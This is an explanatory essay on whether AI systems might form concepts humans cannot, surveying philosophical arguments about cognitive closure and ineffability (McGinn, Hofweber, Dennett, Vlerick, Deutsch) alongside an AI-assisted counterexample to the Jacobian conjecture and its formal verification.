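# Can AI Systems Reason About Concepts That Humans Cannot Form?

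## What it would mean to think beyond human concepts

A concept is a component of thought. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can use either one again in a different thought. People learn new concepts all their lives, and scientists introduce others, but philosophers disagree about whether there are concepts that no human could acquire. This disagreement has practical importance for artificial intelligence because, if such concepts exist, a machine might form them and reason with them, and people might use results whose derivation they could not follow.

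Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask in *Xeno-Interpretability* whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, already contain distinctions of this kind. They distinguish this from more familiar cases, none of which requires a concept that humans cannot have. A system can be far better than people at a task they understand well. It can acquire goals that its makers never intended but could easily describe. It can produce ideas that people were unlikely to think of but understand once they hear them.

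### Concepts, words and experiences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lays out philosophers' three main accounts of what a concept is. In the first, concepts are mental representations, something like words in an internal language. In the second, they are abilities, so having the concept CAT consists of being able to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them. In the third, they are abstract objects, the meanings that different thinkers grasp when they think the same thing. Cognitive scientists mostly use the first account.

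Whichever account of concepts we choose, we can talk coherently about concepts that nobody has acquired. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that if concepts are representations in people's minds, it makes no sense to speak of concepts that nobody will ever have. Defenders of mental representations reply that a representation can be a type with no instances yet, just as a word can be a type that no one has uttered.

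A workable definition is that a concept is an internal representation that a thinker uses to sort things and build thoughts that can be true or false. Sorting alone is not enough. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that a listener can do this without having any representation of /r/ they could use in deliberate thinking. Many theorists also require that concepts recombine freely, so anyone who can think that birds fly and that fish swim should also be able to think that birds swim and fish fly, whether or not those thoughts are true. A person can have a concept without knowing much about its subject. Someone who believes that arthritis occurs in the muscles is mistaken about arthritis but still has the concept.

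Having a concept is different from having a word for it. Russian speakers must choose between *goluboy*, a lighter blue, and *siniy*, a darker one. English speakers can call both "blue", but they can still tell them apart. People often form a new concept before they find a word for it. A good deal of animal research suggests that creatures without language can have concepts too, although some philosophers, such as Donald Davidson, held that they cannot. Birds that hide food retrieve the perishable items first, and those that have stolen from other birds will move their food if another bird saw them hide it. The easiest explanation is that the birds represent kinds of food, places and onlookers.

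Experiencing something is also different from having a concept of it. People can see more shades of colour than they can name, and *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience* gives this as one reason for thinking that an experience can represent the world in ways for which the perceiver has no concepts. People can also state a fact without conveying the experience that goes with it. In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, Thomas Hofweber considers the remark that words cannot express how happy someone is. Words can express that the person is very, very happy, but they fail to make the listener feel the same way, and this failure does not limit which facts people can state. A camera could photograph something that nobody is able to describe, and the photograph would represent the thing without giving anyone a concept of it.

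### Unthought, too long, and out of reach

"Beyond human concepts" can mean at least three things, and they differ enormously in how much they demand.

The mildest case is a thought that nobody has had but that people could follow once told. One example is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps. These are rules that take a list of numbers and return another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space near each point. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) states the conjecture as follows: if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then some other polynomial map undoes the first. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables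 that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. Mathematicians had missed it for decades, yet it fits on a few lines, and *Jacobian conjecture solution*, a post on the website Quantum Calculus, gives short code that anyone can use to confirm that it works.

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles et al., 2026) describes a method for finding such neglected ideas. The method breaks published papers into small conceptual units and trains two models on them. One estimates whether a combination of units would make a coherent research direction, and the other estimates whether existing groups of researchers are in a position to think of it. The method then picks combinations that score high on the first estimate and low on the second. "Alien" in the title therefore means unlikely to occur to anybody, but scientists could still read, argue about and test the ideas.

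A fact can also be too long to take in. Hofweber's example is the distance between every grain of sand on Earth and every other grain. He puts the number of grains at about 10^24, which makes roughly 5 × 10^47 pairs. No one will live long enough to think or state the whole fact. But a person could state the distance between any two grains, and the whole fact is just a long string of such statements joined by "and". Hofweber calls a fact like this *de facto ineffable* because people cannot state it, but only for lack of time and memory.

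The *completely ineffable* is a far more demanding category, consisting of facts that humans could not represent in thought or language even with unlimited time and memory. Nobody can give an example, because completing the sentence "the fact that … is ineffable for us" would state the fact. The best anyone can offer is an analogy with other animals. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece, and a longer life or more memory of the same kind would not help it. A completely ineffable fact would be beyond humans in the way that the Greek crisis is beyond the bee. Hofweber allows that the comparison is loose, since a bee may have no concepts at all. Philosophers say that a type of mind is *cognitively closed* to a property or theory when its ways of forming concepts can never reach it. They disagree about whether human minds are closed to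 anything.

None of this makes the idea of an ineffable fact self-contradictory. An ineffable fact is one that nobody can state, but people may still be able to say many true things about it, including that they cannot state it. It would be odd to claim instead that nothing true can be said about some object, since that claim would itself be a truth about the object.

### The incommunicability test

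Hofweber proposes an *incommunicability test* to distinguish facts that people cannot grasp in principle from facts they merely have not grasped yet. He imagines another creature that grasps the fact and has also mastered a human language. If this creature could communicate the fact to people, then the fact was never beyond them in the relevant sense. The fact counts as ineffable only if the creature would fail however hard it tried and whatever help it gave.

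The test rules out several apparent limits on human thought. Some objects are so far away that no signal from them can have reached Earth, and according to some theories of reference, people cannot think about a particular object without some causal contact with it. An alien that had visited such an object could provide that contact by telling people its name for it. People today refer to Socrates in much the same way, using a name passed down from people who knew him. The test also rules out the sand distances, since the alien could tell people the distance between any two grains, even though there are too many pairs for people to hear about them all.

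If the alien can give people names for anything, it might name the ineffable fact itself. Suppose it calls the fact "Fred". Everyone could then say "Fred is true", and it would seem that people had stated the fact after all. Hofweber thinks this is too easy, so he lets the alien supply names for ordinary objects but not for facts, propositions or anything else that already has the content of a thought. The remaining limits would come mainly from the form of human thought and language, and he calls facts beyond those limits structurally ineffable.

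The test is what a helper could convey, not what it has conveyed so far. For example, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI supplied no explanation with its counterexample to the conjecture. They explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but leave the numbers in front of those combinations as an open problem. That is a real gap in understanding, but someone may yet find the explanation.

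Ineffability differs from both unknowability and ordinary ignorance. Nobody will ever know whether the number of grains of sand on Earth on February 18, 1923, was odd or even, but it is easy to think that it was either one, so the fact is *unknowable* without being ineffable. Hofweber explains the difference for general readers in *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis*, published by Oxford University Press. To know that mercury is toxic, a person has to represent that mercury is toxic and find out that the representation is accurate. Ordinary ignorance is a failure to find out, while what Hofweber calls deep ignorance is a failure to represent, which leaves a person unable even to ask the question. Anything ineffable is therefore also unknowable, but many unknowable things are easy to state.

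The other limit is on understanding. Even a child can say that something exists, but it may be *incomprehensible* why anything exists at all.

### Whose limits count

Whether a concept is beyond humans depends largely on whether "human" means one unaided person, a person with tools, or the whole species over time. With a pencil, a person can multiply two twenty-digit numbers that they couldn't multiply unaided. With the right instrument, they can track infrared light, which the human eye can't detect. Given time, the species as a whole does things that none of its members could have done at the start. Hofweber remarks that becoming able to represent that the universe is expanding was itself an achievement, separate from discovering that it is.

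For complete ineffability, "human" has to be read as generously as possible, to cover anyone, at any date, with any equipment that leaves them with a human mind. Hofweber holds the basic set-up of the human mind fixed and lets time, memory and location vary, and paper, instruments and help from other people belong with the things that vary. Peacocke gives two reasons why people might never acquire some concept: their intellectual limitations might rule it out, or the expanding sun might destroy them first. Only the first reason would put the concept beyond human beings in the strict sense.

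It is harder to say whether groups think beyond human concepts. Glen Weyl, quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), says that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures already show capabilities that individual humans lack. He is surely right that a large company can build things that no employee could build alone. But a capability spread over thousands of people need not involve any concept that all of them lack. Each part of the work may make sense to someone, even if the whole is too much for one person to understand.

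### What counts as productive reasoning

Reasoning that nobody can follow sounds useless, or at least impossible to tell from noise. It would be productive, all the same, if it yielded results that people could check without grasping the concepts behind them. Four sorts of result fit this description:

- A proof, which a computer can check line by line.
- A prediction, which people can compare with what happens.
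- A design, which engineers can build and put under load.
- A win, which the rules of the game settle.

The Jacobian counterexample could be checked without relying on how Claude Fable found it. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in Isabelle, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, and dated their work the day of the announcement.

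Where no such check is available, people have to rely on reputation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a prediction without an explanation to the word of an oracle. The listener has no reason based on the subject matter to believe it, and can only go by outside evidence, such as how often the oracle has been right. They note that trained systems play Go and poker at a superhuman level and work out how proteins fold, and that no human knows how to write such programs by hand.

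Success of this kind is weak evidence for concepts that people lack. The Jacobian map passed every check and its coefficients are still unexplained, but every symbol in it belongs to ordinary algebra. Games raise a further doubt. A commenter on *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that some results in chess are "brute facts" about the entire tree of possible moves, with no short explanation such as "the knight attacks two pieces at once." If so, no mind has a concept that makes the win intelligible, and the player who loses to such a move is missing only an immense amount of calculation.

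### What a trained model is

Current language models are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units that turn one list of numbers into another. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights determine what the network does. An algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets the weights. In *pre-training*, the network repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and after each error the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

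In *post-training*, developers train the model further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. The reward sometimes reflects human preferences, and for mathematics and computer code it can depend on whether the answer is correct. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer.

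As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Pierucci and colleagues write the *internal state* at a given point as z = (z₁, …, zₘ), where each entry is one of the m activations. Any division of the possible states into two groups defines a property, but nearly all such divisions are arbitrary and don't affect what the model does. A *representation* is an internal pattern that reliably tracks some regularity and does affect what the model computes. In a network that processes images, for instance, early layers may come to represent edges, which deeper layers combine into representations of faces.

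Researchers can read every one of these numbers exactly and change any of them, but they often do not know what the numbers represent because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi put it, neural networks are grown and not built. Pierucci and colleagues call a representation in a language model a *xeno-representation* if it has no adequate human counterpart. A xeno-representation might only sort inputs, as English speakers tell /r/ from /l/. To be an *alien concept*, one that a machine uses and that nobody can adequately translate into human concepts, it would also have to combine with other representations into thoughts that can be true or false.

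## Arguments that human minds are closed to part of reality

An alien concept would have to be about something that people cannot adequately grasp. The best-known argument that such a thing exists concerns consciousness. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that people will never understand how the brain produces conscious experience, because human minds cannot form the concept that would explain it.

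### What cognitive closure means

McGinn calls a type of mind M cognitively closed to a property P (or a theory T) if and only if M's concept-forming procedures cannot lead to a grasp of P (or an understanding of T).

Closure is a property of types of mind, so a person who never studied physics is not closed to the electron. A monkey presumably is, because no amount of teaching would give it the concept. Closure depends on what a mind's ways of forming concepts could ever produce, so a long record of failure is at most evidence of it. A mind can be closed to theories as well as properties, because it might have every concept that a theory uses and still be unable to put them together. McGinn (1994), in *The Problem of Philosophy*, distinguishes limits on which concepts a mind can have from limits, such as a short memory, on what it can do with them.

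A mind can also recognize a problem but be closed to its solution. McGinn's example is a mind of the kind David Hume thought humans have, in which every idea is a copy of something perceived. Such a mind could notice that a gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls as it warms, and wonder why. It could never find out, because the explanation involves molecules, which it cannot perceive and so cannot think about. Human minds are evidently not like this, but they must work in some particular way, and McGinn sees no guarantee that this way suffices for every problem people can notice.

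Closure is *relative* when one type of mind can solve a problem that another cannot, as people can do elementary arithmetic and armadillos cannot. It is *absolute* when no possible mind could solve the problem. McGinn leaves open which kind applies to the problem of consciousness, though he would not be surprised if it were absolute. If it is only relative, a mind that solves the problem will have to form concepts differently from the way ours do, perhaps thinking about brains and experiences as abstractly as people think about numbers. McGinn says that our descendants would still fail if they formed concepts as we do, however large their frontal lobes were. By the same reasoning, a machine that merely did human thinking faster would fail too.

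Something can also be closed to us without being complicated. *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary by Kuhn that McGinn approved in June 2026, reports McGinn's comparison of consciousness with language. Pain and vision appeared early in evolution, in animals with fairly simple brains, while language came late and needs a complex brain. Yet people understand a good deal about how language works, and nobody has explained how a brain produces pain. McGinn infers that the explanation of consciousness may be quite simple and that people lack the means to think of it. It would then differ greatly from the distances between all the grains of sand, which are beyond people only because there are so many.

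### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains why brains are conscious. He compares this to the origin of life, where we can be confident that some natural property of matter explains how living things arose from it, whether or not anyone can find out what that property is. He then argues that people have two ways to look for P, by examining their own experience or by studying the brain, and that neither can succeed.

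The argument is easier to make for introspection. A person who attends to a pain learns what it is like, but nothing about neurons or how the pain depends on them. Thinking about the concept of pain does not help either, just as nobody could have discovered biochemistry by thinking about the concept of life. Some functionalists would disagree, because they hold that pain is whatever state results from injury and makes people wince and pull away, and that we can work this out from the ordinary concept. McGinn replies that if the concept contained the solution, it would be amazing that anyone found the problem hard. Pérez, one of his critics, accepts this part of the argument.

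Studying the brain is the more promising route, and McGinn's case against it is weaker. Someone who looks at a living brain sees its shape, colour and texture, and with a microscope sees smaller structures, but never sees the experience. McGinn asks readers to imagine a perceptible feature of the brain that would explain its link to consciousness, and predicts that they will fail. He thinks this is because the senses present things as arranged in space, and no spatial arrangement could explain why there is an experience. Liquidity is different, because we can picture how moving molecules make up a liquid.

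What people can imagine is poor evidence here, as McGinn's own comparison with life suggests. In 1700, nobody could have imagined a feature of matter that would explain how living things inherit their parents' traits. Demircioğlu (2016), in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, objects on different grounds. If nothing spatial can explain consciousness, then P itself is not spatial. But McGinn rejects Descartes' theory as supernatural, and it too explains the mind by something outside space, so Demircioğlu argues that McGinn cannot treat a non-spatial P as an ordinary natural property. Işıkgil (2017), in *An Analysis on McGinn's Mysterianism*, replies that McGinn's two claims do not conflict. McGinn could say that some natural things are not spatial, but he would then have to explain what makes P natural.

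Scientists often form concepts of things that nobody can perceive, so McGinn also has to show that no inference from observations of the brain could lead to P. He suggests that people formed the concept of a molecule by imagining smaller versions of the objects around them, and that smaller versions of what we see in the brain would bring us no closer to P than the originals do. Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals. Transcendental Naturalism and the Future of Philosophy*, objects that physical science uses concepts such as energy, spin and valence, which nobody formed by analogy with objects in space. But McGinn also holds that physical data never require anything but a physical explanation, and spin fits this claim because physicists introduced it to explain physical measurements. He argues that since nobody needs consciousness to explain what they observe in a brain, nobody needs P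 either.

The fallback works only if the data are purely physical, but researchers can also ask people what they are experiencing and find that particular experiences accompany particular brain activity. McGinn himself says that some theory must account for these correlations. An inference that starts from them includes consciousness in its data, and his argument does not rule out that such an inference could lead to P.

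He even gives a reason for optimism. He argues that people can understand how things are connected even when they know them through different faculties, such as touch and sight. This is his reply to the suggestion that the link between brain and experience seems mysterious only because we know the brain through the senses and experience through introspection. If he is right, it is hard to see why people could not form a concept by drawing on perception and introspection together.

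McGinn calls the long record of failure to explain consciousness suggestive but not conclusive. In 1994 he wrote that people who lacked the capacity to answer a question would make no progress for generations, keep returning to the same unsatisfactory theories, and feel tempted to dismiss the question as meaningless. He compares those who ignore such signs to someone who insists that humans could fly if they flapped their arms in the right way. Pérez responds that physicists and linguists also needed concepts far removed from common sense, and found them. She argues that the record would support closure only if something set consciousness apart from those cases, and she does not think McGinn has identified such a difference.

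### Experiences that people cannot have

Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) gives a more convincing example. Bats find their way by echolocation, making calls and listening for the echoes. If echolocation involves conscious experience, that experience is presumably unlike any that people have, and a scientist could learn a great deal about a bat's brain without knowing what it is like. Similarly, someone blind from birth could learn a great deal about color vision without knowing what it is like to see red.

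McGinn uses the example of bats to argue that humans cannot understand some theories. *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences* sets out his reasoning. To understand a theory fully, a person must grasp every concept in it. A theory of how bat brains produce bat experiences would include the concept of those experiences. People could grasp that concept only if they knew what the experiences were like, which would require having them. Since people cannot have bat experiences, they cannot fully understand the theory.

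The philosopher Robert Kirk objected that this sets an impossible standard, since no theory could give its readers an experience. *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences* replies that, for McGinn, readers need the concept to understand a theory, but a good theory need not supply it. A theory could therefore be true and explain everything it should, even if no human could understand it.

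The bat argument doesn't support McGinn's claim about our own consciousness, because people know what human experiences are like. People can also think about bat experience indirectly, as "whatever a bat experiences when it echolocates", but they lack the concept they would get from having the experience. *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re* (McGinn, 2021) illustrates the distinction with the tallest man in the world. Someone can believe on general grounds that the tallest man is over eight feet tall without having met him or knowing anything else about him. Whether people miss a fact by lacking the bat concept is disputed, and Daniel Dennett denied that what it is like to be a bat is beyond us in principle. If they do miss one, the bat is the clearest example of closure, but it concerns only what experiences are like and isn't evidence about, say, physics or mathematics.

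### Mysteries and bounded minds

Other arguments for closure do not depend on consciousness. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the linguist Noam Chomsky divided unanswered questions into *problems*, which human minds can in principle solve, and *mysteries*, which they cannot. The division depends on the species. Pérez gives the example of Thales' theorem in geometry, which is a mystery to a cockroach but a solvable problem for people.

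Chomsky drew an analogy with how children learn to speak. They master an intricate grammar quickly and with little effort, which he explained by an inborn readiness for grammars of a certain form. The same readiness would make languages of a very different form hard or impossible for a child to learn. He thought scientific thinking works similarly. People can come up with good theories because their minds favour certain kinds of hypotheses, but the correct theory of some subject may be of another kind. Such a theory might still be accessible to what he called "a differently organised intelligence". His own candidate for such a mystery was the ordinary creative use of language, meaning how people come to say what they do rather than the grammar they follow.

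Chomsky also allowed for a milder possibility, that people can form the correct theory but would think of so many other hypotheses first that they never reach it in practice. That would be bad luck rather than closure, and a helpful alien could tell us the theory.

The comparison with language is limited. McGinn accepts that nobody is born with a mind prepared for physics. People learn it slowly, using abilities that serve some other purpose. Their success shows that the lack of a special readiness for a subject is not enough to make it a mystery.

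Jerry Fodor argued for limits on more general grounds in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A module is a specialised part of the mind that handles one kind of information, such as speech, largely independently of the rest. A mind made entirely of modules would have limits, but Fodor held that a mind without modules would have them too. He reasoned that any theory of how a mind works must give it some built-in structure, which will allow some thoughts and exclude others. He called this condition *epistemic boundedness*.

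McGinn supported the same conclusion in 1994 by reviewing the main theories of what concepts are. If concepts derive from the senses, creatures with different senses can think different things. If having a concept means being disposed to behave in certain ways, a creature's body limits which concepts it can have. According to other theories, a thinker must have had causal contact with a thing to have a concept of it. McGinn thinks each of these theories is too restrictive, but he doubts that any substantive theory could avoid some condition that a thinker might fail to meet.

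Not all of these conditions would produce closure in the strict sense. A lack of causal contact, for example, does not pass Hofweber's incommunicability test. More generally, even if a mind must meet certain conditions to have a concept, human minds may meet them in every actual case. Fodor and McGinn make it reasonable to doubt that human minds can grasp everything, but they do not establish that there is something we cannot grasp. Vlerick (2014) argues that constraints on a mind do not entail closure.

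### The argument from animals

The most familiar argument for closure starts from the limits of other animals. In his essay for Oxford University Press, Hofweber uses a squirrel, and his reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A squirrel cannot represent the fact that there is an economic crisis in Greece.
2. It fails because its mind is too simple, and more time or evidence would not help.
3. Human minds are more powerful than squirrel minds, but there could be minds that are more powerful still.
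4. There may therefore be facts that those minds can represent and we cannot.

Hofweber thinks we should expect there to be facts that humans cannot represent. He argues that a creature with a brain the size of a truck might be able to represent much more than we can, and that it would be a lucky accident if human brains were just good enough to represent everything. He adds that there might be a great many such facts, and that we might be as ignorant of what is going on around us as a squirrel on the windowsill of the Athens unemployment office is of the crisis around it.

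Evolution seems to support the comparison. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn argues that brains take a lot of energy to build and run, so animals tend to have only the mental abilities that help them survive. He admits there are exceptions, because an ability that evolved for one purpose can have other uses. These exceptions weaken the argument, since our ancestors didn't need to know about electrons and we learned about them anyway. The fact that some knowledge would have been useless to our ancestors is therefore poor evidence that we cannot have it.

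The claim about luck assumes that minds are spread along a scale and that humans occupy an arbitrary place on it. There might instead be a threshold, such as acquiring language, beyond which a mind can represent anything. A species that crossed it would need no further luck to be able to represent all of reality.

Dennett agreed that a chimpanzee can grasp things a dog cannot, and that people can grasp things a chimpanzee cannot, but he objected to extending the series beyond ourselves. He argued that animals cannot even understand the questions they cannot answer, whereas people can in principle understand every sentence of their language. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioğlu, 2016) quotes his example of a library that contains every possible book. One of those books must be the best account of consciousness that anyone could write in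 under five hundred pages of short English sentences. Dennett asked why we couldn't understand the whole book if we can understand each sentence.

The example works only if English can express the explanation. Some book in the library must be the best account in English, but it could still be a bad one if the explanation needs a concept that no English phrase expresses. People can combine their concepts in endless new ways, but this doesn't show that every possible concept is such a combination.

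Uriah Kriegel made a related objection in 2003, which Bevandić explains in detail in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (2017). Rats do not understand trigonometry, but they are not puzzled by it either, whereas people are puzzled by consciousness. Kriegel holds that to understand a question, a person must understand its possible answers. Someone who understands "What is John's weight?" knows that "150 pounds" would be an answer and "yes" would not. If we understand the problem of consciousness, then, we must be able to understand what would solve it.

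This requirement is too strong, because someone can understand a question by knowing only what kind of answer to expect. As Demircioğlu replied, a child can ask where something is even if some possible answers require the theory of relativity, and a colour-blind person can ask what it is like to see red. McGinn knows this much about consciousness, since he wants a theory that makes its link to the brain as unremarkable as the link between the liver and bile.

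McGinn could also concede that we do not fully understand the question. In *Interrogative Closure*, he suggests that when people ask how the mind "depends on" or "emerges from" the brain, they are borrowing words from other subjects for a relation they cannot properly conceive. Even if Kriegel is right, people could still be closed to matters they have no questions about. Kriegel himself says we cannot presume that an evolved mind is free of all such ignorance.

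Demircioğlu defends the animal comparison by distinguishing two kinds of closure. In *linguistic* closure, an animal cannot grasp a property because it cannot understand questions about it. In *non-linguistic* closure, it cannot grasp the property for reasons unrelated to language. Lack of language is not why a colour-blind animal misses redness, and a dog can recognize smells without understanding any question about them. Demircioğlu therefore argues that animals are non-linguistically closed to some properties and that humans are similar to animals in relevant ways, so humans may also be closed to some properties, even if they can ask questions about every property.

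The restated argument answers the objection that language breaks the comparison in every case, but it does so by changing the examples. Colour and smell are matters of perception, and the known limits of human perception need not limit our concepts. People cannot see infrared light, but they have a concept of it. The argument therefore lends some support to the claim that we cannot grasp what it is like to be a bat, but much less to the claim that there are scientific theories we could never understand. Hofweber's squirrel, the most striking example of an animal's limits, would be better evidence about such theories. But the economic crisis it cannot understand involves money, debts and contracts, and quite possibly it cannot grasp these precisely because it has no language, so Dennett's objection fits this example best.

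Neither side has shown whether language gives people access to everything. Demircioğlu claims only that human closure is a plausible hypothesis, and compares the argument to one by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. Reid thought there might be life on other planets because, like Earth, they receive light from the sun and some have moons. These similarities were a reason to take the idea seriously, but not to believe that any particular planet had life.

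## Whether notation, tools and time remove the limits

The arguments for closure start from what the human brain is like, but people do most of their hard thinking with the help of writing, calculation, instruments and other people. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, accepts that biology limits how people can think, but denies that this must put some part of the world beyond their understanding. He accuses Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn of confusing a representation with the thing it represents, and the unaided mind with the aided one.

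### Different representations of the same thing

Vlerick imagines two creatures that can each locate a point in space. One gives the point's coordinates on a horizontal and a vertical axis. The other divides space into frames, divides each frame into smaller frames, and names the small frame that contains the point. The second creature may be unable to think in coordinates, yet it can locate the same point just as precisely. Likewise, aliens might have theories that no human could follow, while humans represent the same parts of the world in their own way.

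The philosopher Alvin Goldman compared true representations to clothes that fit. Garments of many styles can fit the same body, though whether each one fits depends on the body's shape. Vlerick thinks that anyone who infers closure from constraints must be assuming that each fact has only one correct representation.

Vlerick's example is a favourable one because the two creatures only have to locate points. Suppose the first creature can also write x² + y² = 1. It can then state that certain points form a circle and work out where a line crosses it. The second creature can locate as many of these points as it likes and may still have no way to state what they have in common. The example shows that a mind can lack a way of thinking about something and still have access to it, but not that this is always so.

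### Minds with tools

Vlerick thinks it is misguided to estimate what people can know by examining their brains, just as it would be to estimate how much a crane can lift by testing its operator's strength. McGinn had suggested that people can judge their mental abilities much as they judge their physical ones, knowing that they walk naturally, learn to swim with effort, and should not even attempt to fly. Vlerick points out that people do fly, in aeroplanes. Similarly, a chemist who cannot sense acidity can see litmus paper turn red, and a colour-blind man can pick out red things by relying on his wife.

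Vlerick expects McGinn to reply that people lack the right kind of thought, and that no amount of computing power will provide it. This reply has some force, because a tool is useful only if a human can understand what it produces. A radio telescope turns waves that nobody can sense into a picture, but an astronomer still has to interpret the picture. If the explanation of consciousness required a concept that no human could form, a machine might print the explanation, but nobody could use it.

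Vlerick answers that tools also change how people think. He reads Kant as saying that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as separate and absolute. If that was true of the unaided mind, then mathematics allowed Einstein to conceive of something that was unthinkable without it. McGinn also conjectured that people understand things only by breaking them into parts and finding laws for how the parts combine, and that consciousness cannot be understood this way. Vlerick objects that nobody can know whether people will always think this way, because nobody can predict what tools they will have, just as Aristotle could not have predicted the ones Einstein used.

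### Accurate theories that are hard to picture

McGinn's reply assumes that people must understand what a tool gives them, but they can understand a theory to different degrees. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) distinguish *representational access*, the ability to develop an accurate theory of something, from *imaginative understanding*, an intuitive grasp of the theory. Their simplest example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Each corner has four coordinates, each 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 corners. Mathematicians can also work out its edges, faces and symmetries, but probably none of them can picture it as they can picture a cube.

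Quantum mechanics is the main example. It assigns each possible outcome of an experiment a number called an amplitude, which can be negative or complex, and the square of the amplitude's size is the probability of that outcome. When a particle can reach a detector by two routes, physicists add the amplitudes for the routes before squaring. If the amplitudes are ½ and −½, the particle arrives with probability ¼ when only one route is open, but never arrives when both are open, because the amplitudes add up to 0. The arithmetic is easy, but it is very hard to imagine how opening a second route could stop a particle from arriving.

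Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue against McGinn that a theory can be easy to grasp but false, like Ptolemy's account of the sun circling the Earth, or true but baffling. They say McGinn's evidence shows only how baffling consciousness is, not that a true theory of it is out of reach. Boudry and colleagues add a dilemma. Either people are closed to the quantum world, in which case closure is compatible with having an extremely accurate theory, or they are not, in which case bewilderment is poor evidence of closure.

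This is an objection to McGinn's appeals to bewilderment, but he also argued that neither introspection nor the study of the brain could lead anyone to the property that explains consciousness. If that argument were sound, people would never arrive at the theory, whether or not they would find it baffling.

Quantum mechanics is also a poor model for a concept that humans cannot form, because physicists defined amplitudes using mathematics they already had, and they develop intuitions about amplitudes with practice. As Boudry and colleagues describe, a beginner has to trust the calculation, but an expert can often tell that an answer is wrong before finding the mistake.

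### Slowing down without stopping

Boudry and colleagues expect each step in science to take more effort than the last, but they doubt that further progress will ever become impossible. Max Planck, a founder of quantum theory, had already complained that every advance makes the next one harder and requires a finer division of labour.

Boudry and colleagues also imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have reported that humans could never understand curved space-time because they evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity. Human biology has changed little since then, yet people now understand curved space-time. Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who declares a problem unsolvable has to show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring people closer to a solution.

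Nobody could meet that demand, even if the problem were unsolvable. Optimists also cannot show that some combination of tools will work, and Boudry and colleagues allow that parts of reality may never be fully represented. A slowdown in research would also be hard to interpret, because it could happen either when the remaining work takes more labour or when researchers keep working around a concept they cannot form. More time and money would help only in the first case.

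### What a writable store adds

The physicist David Deutsch goes further and argues that people can understand anything that any other mind can. He starts from the theory of computation, in which giving a machine somewhere to write can change what it can do.

The brackets match in (()()) but not in (())), and a machine with a fixed memory cannot check this correctly for every formula. Suppose its memory can be in only n different states, and it starts afresh on each of n + 1 inputs: no opening brackets, one, two, and so on up to n. There are more inputs than states, so at least two of the inputs, say i brackets and j brackets, must leave the machine in the same state. If i closing brackets then follow each of these inputs, the machine should accept the first formula and reject the second. But it was in the same state both times and has received the same symbols since, so it must give the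 same answer to both. A larger fixed memory only increases the depth of nesting at which the machine fails.

The machine can solve this problem if it can write. It makes a mark for each opening bracket and erases one for each closing bracket. The formula fails if a closing bracket has no mark to erase, or if any marks remain at the end. A child could follow these rules, and they work at any depth if there is enough paper.

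In 1936, Alan Turing described a *universal* machine, one with a writable store that could carry out any procedure that any machine of its kind could, given the right instructions. People can do the same work by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains that a method counts as mechanical only if a person could in principle carry it out with paper and pencil, in a finite number of steps, without insight or ingenuity. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a universal machine can carry out every such method.

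Deutsch extends this to physics. Quanta Magazine (2015) describes his principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, such as a supernova or the formation of a black hole. Brains are physical, so a universal computer could simulate an alien's brain. In the interview *The Deutsch Files II* (Naval, 2024), Deutsch says that aliens' computers could have more speed and memory than ours but could not compute anything that ours cannot.

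Boudry and colleagues similarly suggest that other animals may be like an adding machine, which has rigid limits, while people may be like a universal computer, which fails only at tasks that need infinite resources. If so, there is a threshold between squirrels and people, and we can't infer our limits from the squirrel's.

### From computing to explaining

The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. David Deutsch answered him in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a passage quoted in the forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. If human brains lack only speed and memory, he argues, computers can make up the difference. He thinks the claim that they lack something else, so that other beings could understand what people never will, amounts to saying that the world cannot be explained,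 which is no better than appealing to the gods. He concludes that people can explain anything that can be explained. He also guesses that any true AI would be a general-purpose explainer like us. If so, none of its concepts would be permanently beyond people.

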